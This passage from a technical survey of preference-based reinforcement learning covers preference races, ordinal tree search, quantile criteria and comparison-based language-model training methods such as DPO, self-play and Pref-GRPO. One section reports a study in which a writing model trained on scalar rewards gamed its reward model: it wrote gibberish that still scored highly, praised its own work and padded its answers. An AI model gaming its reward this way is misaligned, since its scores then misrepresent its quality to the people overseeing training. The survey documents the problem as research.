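If no win probability is exactly one half and N is large enough, the algorithm selects the requested number of top options with probability at least 1 − δ. If the Smith set has no more than that many options, the selection contains all of it. Otherwise, every selected option belongs to the Smith set.

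Close contests take many runs, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the win probability and one half. In the cycle above, this distance is 1/18, or about 0.056. With three options, δ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, about 9,300 runs of each option are enough to guarantee that the intervals settle all three pairs. The published theorem gives a limit eight times lower, which appears to be a mistake, because the margin at that lower limit would still be about 0.079, larger than the distance.

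Using all n² pairs also makes the method unsuitable for a human judge. With 100 runs per option, a single pair of options requires 10,000 comparisons.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the race on artificial data, where it had to find the best five of ten options. They compared it with a race that estimates average values, using tasks where both methods should choose the same five. Across 1,000 repetitions at each difficulty level, the preference-based race used significantly fewer samples and was about as accurate or better in most cases. Part of the advantage may come from the scale of the quantities being estimated. The margin of error for averages depends on the range of possible values, which the researchers set at 8 for normally distributed data, whereas a win probability always lies between 0 and 1.

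They then used the race to train policies for the chemotherapy simulation. An evolutionary search generates seven policies by random variation, races them, keeps the best three and uses those to generate the next seven. The search needs only a ranking, not numerical rewards. Unlike PBPI's policies, its policies can set any dose between 0 and 1. In both versions of the simulation, no other method had a better average on both tumour size and toxicity.

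The theoretical guarantee covers a single race, not the whole search. The experiments never used more than 100 runs per policy in a race. With seven policies and δ = 0.2, the basic margin after 100 runs is 0.23, so the program can rank two policies only if one wins more than about 73% of their comparisons. The researchers narrowed this margin, and they suggest that mistakes in one generation may do little harm because the search can correct them later.

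### A random choice that nothing beats

The Smith set identifies the options in a cycle but doesn't determine which one to pick. A program can pick A, B or C at random, with probability one third each. Against A, it ties when it picks A, has a slight advantage when it picks C, and has an equal disadvantage when it picks B. Overall, it wins against A exactly as often as it loses, and the same is true against B, C or any mixture of the three.

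Decision theorists have a general model for such preferences, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. A function φ(f, g) measures how strongly someone prefers outcome f to outcome g. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(g, f) = −φ(f, g). To compare two policies with outcome distributions p and q, we average φ over all pairs of outcomes:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(f) · q(g) · φ(f, g)

The policy with distribution p is better if the result is positive. Setting φ to 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie gives the win-probability rule. Setting φ to the difference between two numerical scores gives the ordinary comparison of expected scores, which cannot produce a cycle.

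Choosing a policy then resembles a game in which two players each pick a policy and the one with the better outcome wins. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that any such finite game has a random strategy that no other strategy beats. Self-play methods for language models also use this idea. The strategy needn't pick each option with equal probability. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, by Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, gives an example with three dice that beat one another in a cycle, where the best strategy is to pick them with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13.

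Their algorithm learns such a strategy without a model of the environment. It records how often each final outcome has occurred and rewards a new outcome according to how it compares with that record. Ordinary Q-learning searches for the policy with the highest reward. If most past outcomes were B, A earns the highest reward. As A becomes more common in the record, C becomes the better choice, and then B again. The record changes more slowly than the action values, which gives Q-learning time to adapt. The researchers prove that the overall frequencies of the outcomes approach those of an optimal strategy, apart from a small error due to exploration.

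This guarantee applies to the record, not to the program's latest policy. At any moment, Q-learning produces a single best response, such as A, which another action can beat. To use the result, a program has to reproduce the mixture instead of keeping only the last policy.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a car race against the clock, where driving faster raises the risk of leaving the track. Finishing is always better than elimination, and finishing sooner is better than finishing later. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, using penalties of 10, 25 and 40 for elimination and a cost for each unit of time:

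| Method | Eliminated | Average finishing time | Win-probability method wins | Win-probability method loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 41% | 5.29 | – | – |
| Penalty of 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% | 36% |
| Penalty of 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% | 34% |
| Penalty of 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% | 34% |

The win-probability method achieved a competitive balance between speed and safety without a penalty to tune. But its lead over the lowest penalty is tiny, so a well-chosen penalty would have worked about as well. Accepting a 41% chance of elimination may be right in a race, but the same rule would be alarming on a public road.

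Randomising is also easier to justify in a contest than elsewhere, because a player who always throws the same die gives the opponent an advantage. A doctor has no opponent, and choosing randomly between A, B and C is no better for the patient than choosing any one of them, except that it avoids settling on an option that another one beats.

### When the best plan changes along the way

Even without cycles, an order-based criterion can recommend one action at the start of a task and a different one later. Suppose a traveller is going to a concert. There is a 40% chance that her first train doesn't run, in which case she misses the concert. Otherwise she reaches a junction, where she can take either a slow train that will certainly get her there late or a fast connection that has a 70% chance of getting her there on time and a 30% chance of making her miss the concert.

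| Judged from | Median result with slow train | Median result with fast connection | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The junction | Late | On time | Fast connection |
| The start | Late | Misses the concert | Slow train |

From the start, the fast connection gives a total chance of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 of missing the concert, so its median outcome is missing it. With the slow train, this chance is only 0.4. A traveller who planned by the median would choose the slow train, then want to switch to the fast connection at the junction. If her first train had been perfectly reliable, she would have planned to take the fast connection. The best action at the junction therefore depends on the risk from her first train, even though that risk has passed by the time she gets there.

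This undermines policy iteration, because a program that improved its policy one state at a time would switch to the fast connection and make the median of the whole journey worse. The expected return doesn't have this problem, since the chance of missing the first train adds the same amount to both options. Win probability has the same problem as the median, as the earlier example of mild and severe cases showed.

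*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes the same inconsistency. Gilbert and Weng list three ways to respond:

- Choose the best action again in every state, even if the overall result is worse.
- Choose a plan at the start and stick to it.
- Choose a plan that is a compromise between what looks best at the start and what will look best later.

Gilbert and Weng stick to the original plan. This is easier once the learner knows which outcome to aim for. If the target is to arrive at all, a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for missing the concert turns the journey into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The slow train then has the higher expected reward both at the junction (1 against 0.7) and from the start (0.6 against 0.42).

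A program could find the target for the lower median by testing each outcome, from best to worst, until some policy has a probability above one half of achieving that outcome or a better one. The traveller has at most a 42% chance of arriving on time, but one plan gives her a 60% chance of arriving either on time or late, so the target is arriving late. Gilbert and Weng's algorithm, which extends Q-learning, learns the target and the policy together by updating them at different speeds. They tested it on a model of the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, in which a contestant repeatedly decides whether to risk the money won so far.

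A quantile doesn't reflect what happens away from its chosen point. A plan with a 49% chance of disaster can have the same median as a plan with none. With a low value of τ, the learner avoids disasters but ignores improvements to the more common outcomes.

### Tree search with ordered grades

Programs that plan a game move by move often use Monte Carlo tree search. The program follows promising moves from the current position, adds a new position to its tree, plays random moves from there, and records the result for every move on the path. After many repetitions, it has an estimate for each possible first move. To decide which move a to explore next, the standard version looks for the highest value of

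average result of a + 2C · √( 2 ln n / n_a )

where n counts the visits to the position and n_a the times the program has tried a. The second term favours moves that it has rarely tried, and C controls its weight.

Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replace a move's average result with its Borda score, which is its average chance of beating each other available move. Ties again count as half a win. Suppose one move has produced results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and another 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The standard version favours the first move because its average is higher (0.4 against 0.3), but the ordinal version favours the second because it wins two thirds of the comparisons.

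The ordinal version can also take more risks. Standard tree search has a reputation for avoiding worthwhile risks in games, because a few deaths lower the average score of a jump that usually succeeds. The ordinal version chooses the jump if it leads to a better outcome more often than not.

An earlier method from 2018 compared pairs of results directly, so it had to follow two moves at every level of the tree. A path of 10 positions became a subtree with 512 different runs. The ordinal method stores the grade of each result, so it can follow one path at a time and compare the new result with all the old ones. However, every result must have a place on one ordered scale, so the method can't handle incomparable results.

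Joppen and Fürnkranz tested the methods on seven video games, with four limits on the number of simulated moves. They played 40 games with each of 36 combinations of settings and reported the best combination for each method. Among the five methods ranked in a 2021 version of their paper, the ordinal one had an average rank of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for standard tree search and 3.5 for the method from 2018. Its lead over both was statistically significant.

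Most of that lead over standard tree search comes from higher scores rather than more wins. Of the 28 combinations of game and limit, the ordinal version won more often in 7 and less often in 6. In the other 15, the two won equally often, and the ordinal version always had the higher average score. In one mushroom-collecting game, both won every time at the highest limit, but the ordinal version averaged 72.5 and standard tree search averaged 44.4.

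The standard version also depended on a numerical reward the researchers had to invent. They put lost games in the lowest third of the scale, unfinished games in the middle third and won games in the top third. They acknowledge that a better reward would probably improve the standard version's results. Because they didn't tune this reward, the comparison shows that the ordinal method works well without tuning, but it doesn't show that the method would beat the standard version under every numerical reward.

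Both versions used the same number of simulated moves, but updating a Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average. This time grows with the number of different grades, and *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) proposes limiting it by grouping similar grades.

### Ordered grades in Q-learning

Tree search plans from the current position, whereas Q-learning stores what it has learned about each state. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, adapt it to ordered grades by replacing each action value with a list D(s, a), which estimates how often each grade will follow the action, with later grades counting for less. After each step, the program updates the list with a learning rate α:

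D(s, a) ← D(s, a) + α · [ e + γD(s′, a′) − D(s, a) ]

The list e has a 1 for the grade the program just received and 0 for the others, and a′ is the action that currently looks best in the next state s′. Suppose the grades are bad, fair and good, the program receives a fair grade, γ is 0.9 and the next state's list is (1, 0, 4). The update moves the old list towards (0.9, 1, 3.6). To compare actions, the program divides each list by its total to get probabilities, so (0.9, 1, 3.6) becomes about (0.16, 0.18, 0.65). It then calculates how often a random grade from one action's list is better than a random grade from another's.

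The lists of grade frequencies obey a version of the Bellman equation, because frequencies are numbers even when grades aren't. This solves policy evaluation but not policy improvement. The program still chooses the action with the highest win probability in each state, so the policy improvement theorem doesn't apply.

Dividing by the total also removes information about how long a run lasts. If every step of a task has the same grade, every action gets a win probability of one half, even if one action leads to the goal in 10 steps and another in 100. A designer therefore has to assign a separate, better grade to reaching the goal.

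For larger problems, Zap and colleagues use neural networks to predict the lists. On several standard benchmark tasks, the ordinal versions performed about as well as ordinary Q-learning and deep Q-networks, its neural-network version. The researchers also report initial evidence that the ordinal versions do better when the numerical rewards are simple and took less work to design.

### Frequent small gains and rare disasters

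Suppose a new route to work saves a minute on 99 days out of 100 and causes a serious crash on the other. The route wins 99% of comparisons with the old one, and its median result is a minute saved, so a learner that chooses by win probability or by the median would take it. Zap and colleagues suggest that an ordinal learner can avoid an outcome completely by giving it the lowest grade, but their scoring rule gives that grade no special weight, so a crash counts as one lost comparison, the same as arriving a minute late.

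Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge this problem in the 2021 version. Under their ordinal rule, a program deciding whether to treat a patient would choose a treatment that kills 49% of patients if it helped the rest. They therefore propose a hierarchy in which the program first compares treatments only by whether patients survive, and removes any that are significantly worse than the best. It then uses the full order of outcomes to choose among the remaining treatments.

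They tested this with four simulated treatments, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect wellbeing. One treatment gave perfect wellbeing to 80% of patients and killed 20%, and another did the reverse. The other two always gave 0.6 and 0.7. Each method treated 500 patients, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. With one middling setting for exploration, the results were:

| Method | Average wellbeing | Deaths |
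|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.780 | 80.5 |
| Highest win probability | 0.784 | 84.5 |
| Survival first, then win probability | 0.699 | 4.6 |

Win probability did no better than the average at preventing deaths. Only the hierarchy prevented more, with some loss of wellbeing. For these four treatments, a score below −0.5 for death would be enough to make the treatment that always gives 0.7 the best on average, although Joppen and Fürnkranz argue that no numerical score can express the priority of preventing deaths.

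The score for death would have to change with the options. If the risky treatment killed only 1% of patients and gave everyone else perfect wellbeing, death would need a score below −29 to rule out the treatment. The hierarchy needs no such adjustment and would rule out the treatment once enough patients had been observed to detect the extra deaths. But many patients would accept a 1% risk of death for a full recovery, and a rule that puts survival first can't reflect that preference.

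## Comparing sampled continuations in language-model training

PBPI needs a simulator that can start from any state, which is very easy to provide for text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is a policy that gives each possible token a probability. To return to an earlier state, a program copies the text up to that point and lets the model continue. Cho and colleagues point out that the prompt and the response determine the next state, so the environment adds no randomness and two continuations of the same text differ only because the model samples its tokens.

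Models that use tools are harder to reset, because a program can't undo a booking or restore yesterday's search results. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan trips and used a prompted model to simulate the results of flight and train searches.

The list of actions is a bigger departure from PBPI. With 50,000 tokens, pairwise label ranking would need about 1.25 billion models, and if an action is a whole answer, nobody could even list the options. Current methods therefore sample a few continuations, compare them, and make the better ones more probable:

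| | PBPI | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Where runs start | Sample states | Prompts, or partly written answers |
| What the program compares | Every pair of actions | A few sampled continuations |
| What it trains | A new label ranker each round | The existing policy |

This shared structure doesn't show that one method came from the other. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2010 chapter by Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier on ranking by pairwise comparison, the technique behind PBPI's label ranker, but they don't cite PBPI. In the lecture *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) lists the 2012 paper on PBPI beside direct preference optimisation because both go from preferences to a policy without first estimating a reward. The list groups the methods by type and doesn't claim that one influenced the other.

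### A probability ratio in place of the return

Before 2023, the usual method fitted a reward model to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, then used reinforcement learning to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the learned reward and π_ref the model before this training. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the policy for moving away from π_ref, and a larger η allows it to move further.

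Rafailov and colleagues noticed in 2023 that this problem has an exact solution. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, give it in the form

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(η · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/η) · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + (1/η) · log Z(x)

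The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a judge compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a log-probability ratio, which takes the place of the return. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy without a separate reward model. For a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ( (1/η) · [ log (π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log (π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

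where σ is the logistic function. If η is 1 and training doubles the winner's probability while halving the loser's, the difference in brackets is log 4, and the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.8.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. It would be the same if the winner's probability fell to half its original value and the loser's to an eighth, with the lost probability going to answers that nobody has compared. Wu and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that a pairwise loss can widen the gap without making the preferred answer more likely.

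DPO can learn from a fixed set of comparisons between answers, which may come from other models. Iterated DPO is closer to PBPI because it also replaces its comparisons every round. In each round, the current model writes new answers, a judge compares them, and DPO runs again on the new pairs. Cho and colleagues report that DPO has outperformed methods with a separate reward model, particularly on language models. However, when Wu and colleagues used iterated DPO with the verdicts of a small judging model, the trained model's performance on other benchmarks tended to decline.

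### Winning against the current policy

DPO still assumes a hidden return, so it can't represent a judge whose preferences form a cycle. Self-play methods drop this assumption. They ask only how often an answer beats a random answer from the current policy π_t, written P(y ≻ π_t | x), and update the policy by

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t | x))

Here η is a step size. Wu and colleagues approximate the logarithm of the normalising constant by η/2, so the training target for each answer becomes

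log [π_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x)] = η · (P(y ≻ π_t | x) − 1/2)

With η = 1, an answer that wins 75% of its comparisons should become about 28% more probable, one that wins 25% should become about 22% less probable, and one that wins half should keep its current probability. Each answer has its own target, whereas DPO sets only the gap between two answers.

*RSPO* (2025) describes the goal of most self-play methods for language models as a policy that no other policy beats on average. Such a policy may have to choose at random among several answers, which a language model can do because it already samples its answers. The earlier warning about cycles still applies, since the policy from the latest round may do worse than a mixture of the policies from all rounds. Wu and colleagues mention one algorithm whose last policy provably converges, but the proof covers only policies stored as tables.

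Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 60,000 prompts, using a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, rose by more than 11 points to 28.53%. The method also beat iterated DPO on three other benchmarks. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) compared judges instead of training methods. With the same self-play training, a judge that can represent cyclic preferences led to higher win rates than a Bradley–Terry reward model. But self-play optimises win rates, so they are a favourable measure for it.

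### Continuations from a shared prefix

The methods so far compare whole answers, which brings back the credit assignment problem. A proof with nine sound steps and one mistake can lose to a correct proof, and training then makes all ten steps less likely. EPMC looked for later states that two runs had in common, but this doesn't work for text. The state contains everything written so far, so two answers that differ in one token never reach the same state again.

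A program can instead create the shared state on purpose:

1. It takes an answer from the current model and cuts it off after some step.
2. It samples two possible next steps from that point.
3. It lets the current model complete the answer several times after each step.
4. It prefers the step whose completions turn out better.

This is PBPI's comparison of two actions in a state, with steps of text as the actions. The program can then apply the DPO loss with the prompt and the shared text s in place of x, and the two steps a_w and a_l in place of the answers:

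−log σ( (1/η) · [ log (π(a_w | s) / π_ref(a_w | s)) − log (π(a_l | s) / π_ref(a_l | s)) ] )

Only the two steps affect this loss, so neither the shared text nor the completions receive any credit or blame.

As in PBPI, chance can make the worse option look better. Suppose a mathematical solution ends correctly 70% of the time after one step and 50% of the time after another. With eight completions each, the better step has more correct endings in about 72% of trials, the same number in 14% and fewer in 14%. A program could discard narrow wins, as PBPI does, but would then learn from fewer steps. The method also requires generating a lot of text, since comparing two candidates at each of ten steps takes 160 completions, whereas comparing two whole answers takes two. The preferences apply only to the current model, which may complete a sound but unfamiliar approach badly.

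*ArenaFlow* (2026) instead ranks whole trajectories in a tournament, turns each rank into a score, and passes the scores down to smaller parts of the trajectory. This avoids the extra completions, but the judge still evaluates the trajectory as a whole, so the program has to infer which part led to the verdict.

### Win rates within a group

A fourth mechanism uses comparisons inside group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples G answers to a prompt, gives each a reward R, and calculates

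A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The basic update moves the policy in the direction

Σ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x)

which makes answers with positive scores more probable and the others less so. Most versions also limit how far the policy can move in one update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, used this algorithm to train an image generator and replaced the reward with a win rate:

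w_i = (number of other samples that sample i beats) / (G − 1)

Four answers to the same prompt give six comparisons. If W beats X, Y and Z, X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z, the scores are:

| Answer | Wins | Win rate | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.34 |
| X | 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Y | 1 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Z | 0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

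Every token in an answer receives that answer's score, so the update encourages all of W, including any weak sentences.

These scores depend only on how the answers rank. If W is excellent and the other three are nearly worthless, a reward model might give 0.95, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. GRPO would turn those rewards into 1.73, −0.55, −0.58 and −0.60, so the update would discourage all three bad answers. With win rates, X still gets 0.45 because two other answers were slightly worse, so training makes X more likely even though it is bad.

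Close comparisons cause a different error. When four answers are equally good and the judge picks the winner of each pair at random, the six wins can't divide equally among the four answers, so some score higher than others. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these random differences up to the usual size, and the resulting update is as large as one based on real differences in quality.

Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about numerical rewards. A reward model often gives similar images almost identical scores, and GRPO inflates these meaningless differences when it divides by their tiny standard deviation. They call the result an illusory advantage and argue that win rates avoid it by spreading the rewards out. But after the division, both kinds of score have the same standard deviation, so win rates help only if the judge ranks similar images more reliably than the reward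 model does. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that with two samples, GRPO uses only which reward is higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.9 and spreading the rewards out has no effect.

Some methods filter out unreliable comparisons. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) train models for role-playing and show the judge each pair of responses twice, once in each order. If the verdict changes with the order, they treat the pair as a tie and drop it, and a prompt with only ties causes no update. This catches a bias toward one position but not a consistent preference for longer answers, so they also give long winners a smaller reward.

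*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme for creative writing that takes less computation. It picks one answer from the group at random as a reference, then gives every answer a score of 1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't. An unusually strong or weak reference makes almost all the scores equal, so the method discards any group of 16 in which 13 or more scores have the same sign. This removes uninformative groups, but it can also remove a group in which one answer was far better than the rest.

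### No measure of overall progress

When four sampled answers are compared in pairs, the six comparisons always produce six wins, so the average win rate is one half however good the answers are. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that GRPO still changes the policy, because it trains each answer to beat the others in its group. In general, the updates don't follow the gradient of any objective, so no single quantity has to increase during training. If the margins were exactly proportional to differences in a hidden return, the updates would raise the expected return, but if preferences form a cycle, the policy can keep moving around it.

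Competition within the group can also reduce variety. Cao and colleagues therefore add a reward for answers that differ in meaning from the rest. According to Gao and colleagues, GRPO underweights a bonus for differences between pairs of answers, giving it no weight in groups of two, a third of the intended weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. They tested this on opinion-survey questions, where the model had to reproduce the spread of human answers. When trained using GRPO with groups of two, the model settled on the majority answer, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

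### Who makes the comparisons

People could not compare answers fast enough for these training loops. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons for one prompt. Zhang and colleagues reduce this to 30 with a knockout tournament. They first compare each answer with one that the model writes by always choosing its most probable token, then use the results to keep strong answers from meeting in the early rounds. In groups of eight, this method scored 32.5% on a measure of success, while comparing every pair scored 32.9%. A double-elimination tournament with random pairings used the same number of comparisons as the knockout tournament and scored 30.2%.

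Even with the knockout, eight prompts need 240 comparisons, and as in PBPI, every update needs new ones. In all these studies of text, a language model therefore makes the comparisons during training, and another model makes them for the images. People's judgments mostly come earlier, as training data for the judge. *StoryAlign* (2026), for example, describes 43,827 pairs of creative texts that people had labelled.

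A model's preferences can differ from a person's and have their own biases. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the first answer higher about 60% of the time. Their own judge initially favored the second answer, but training removed most of that bias. The earlier evidence that people compare more reliably than they score therefore doesn't show that models do too.

### Comparisons against scalar reward models

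Three studies trained the same starting model with comparisons and with scalar rewards, which are single numerical scores for each sample. In all three, comparisons did better on the researchers' main measure:

| Study | Task | Measure | Scalar rewards | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Images from text | Benchmark score out of 100 | 63.62 | 69.46 |
| Jia and colleagues | Chinese creative writing | Score from a reward model | 2.83 | 3.84 |
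| Zhang and colleagues | Trip planning | Win rate against reference answers | 16.4% | 41.8% |

In the image study, training on scalar rewards from one reward model produced oversaturated colours, and training on those from another made the pictures unnaturally dark even as their scores kept rising. Training on win rates avoided both faults and gave the best results on three quality measures not used in training. But the comparisons came from UnifiedReward-Think and the scores from UnifiedReward, so some of the improvement may come from the change of judge.

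Jia and colleagues saw a more extreme failure. The model they trained on scalar rewards sometimes wrote gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, ahead of 8.29 for the model trained on comparisons. It had also learned to praise its own work, and its answers contained an average of 417 units of unnecessary explanation, compared with 58 for the other model. Yet on one test of creative writing, the judge that made the comparisons agreed with the recorded preferences only 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the scalar reward model. A less accurate judge can apparently be harder to exploit, though the two trained writing models also used different training algorithms.

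A human evaluation gave a weaker result. Jia and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from example answers, trained it both ways, and had people compare the results on 166 prompts. They judged the version trained on comparisons better on 28, equal on 120 and worse on 18. If the two versions were equally likely to win, the 46 decided prompts would split at least this unevenly nearly one time in five, so the lead may be due to chance.

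The trip-planning result is the largest but is hard to interpret. Training with scalar rewards left the model at 16.4%, where it had started. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose scores for similar answers fell within a narrow range and varied about as much when it judged the same answer repeatedly. However, the judge in the comparison-based method also saw the model's reasoning and tool use, whereas the scalar judge saw only the final answer, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of comparing answers from the benefit of giving the judge more information. One of the two models that evaluated the results had also supplied the training comparisons, but the evaluators' verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time, which makes it unlikely that the whole gain reflects that model's preferences.

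### When a program can check the answer

A program can check many answers in mathematics and programming. Researchers mostly use such checks where they exist and keep comparisons for tasks without a correct answer. For this reason, Jia and colleagues apply their pairwise judge only to writing, and StoryAlign divides the tasks in the same way. *UniCreative* (2026) argues for comparisons in creative writing on similar grounds and adds that they reduce the advantage of wordy answers. The other studies use comparisons for role-playing, trip planning, research reports and images.

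Because of this division of tasks, few experiments directly test comparisons against automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues did use their tournament for map searches with explicit accuracy measures, and report a clear improvement over a baseline, but they don't report how well training directly on those measures would have worked.

For right-or-wrong answers, comparisons add nothing in GRPO if they only reflect correctness. If three of four answers are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO turns them into 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. Comparing the answers by correctness and counting ties as half a win gives win rates of 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0, which GRPO turns into the same scores. The same happens in any group with both right and wrong answers, because each method produces only two values and gives the correct answers the higher one.

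Both methods also fall silent when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, the average size of GRPO's scores is proportional to

√(ρ(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of answers that pass. A question that the model answers correctly half the time therefore has about five times the influence of one that it answers correctly 99% of the time.

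A judge who doesn't just follow the check could rank four correct proofs by clarity, which a checker can't do. But that judge could also prefer a fluent proof with a mistake to a clumsy but correct one.
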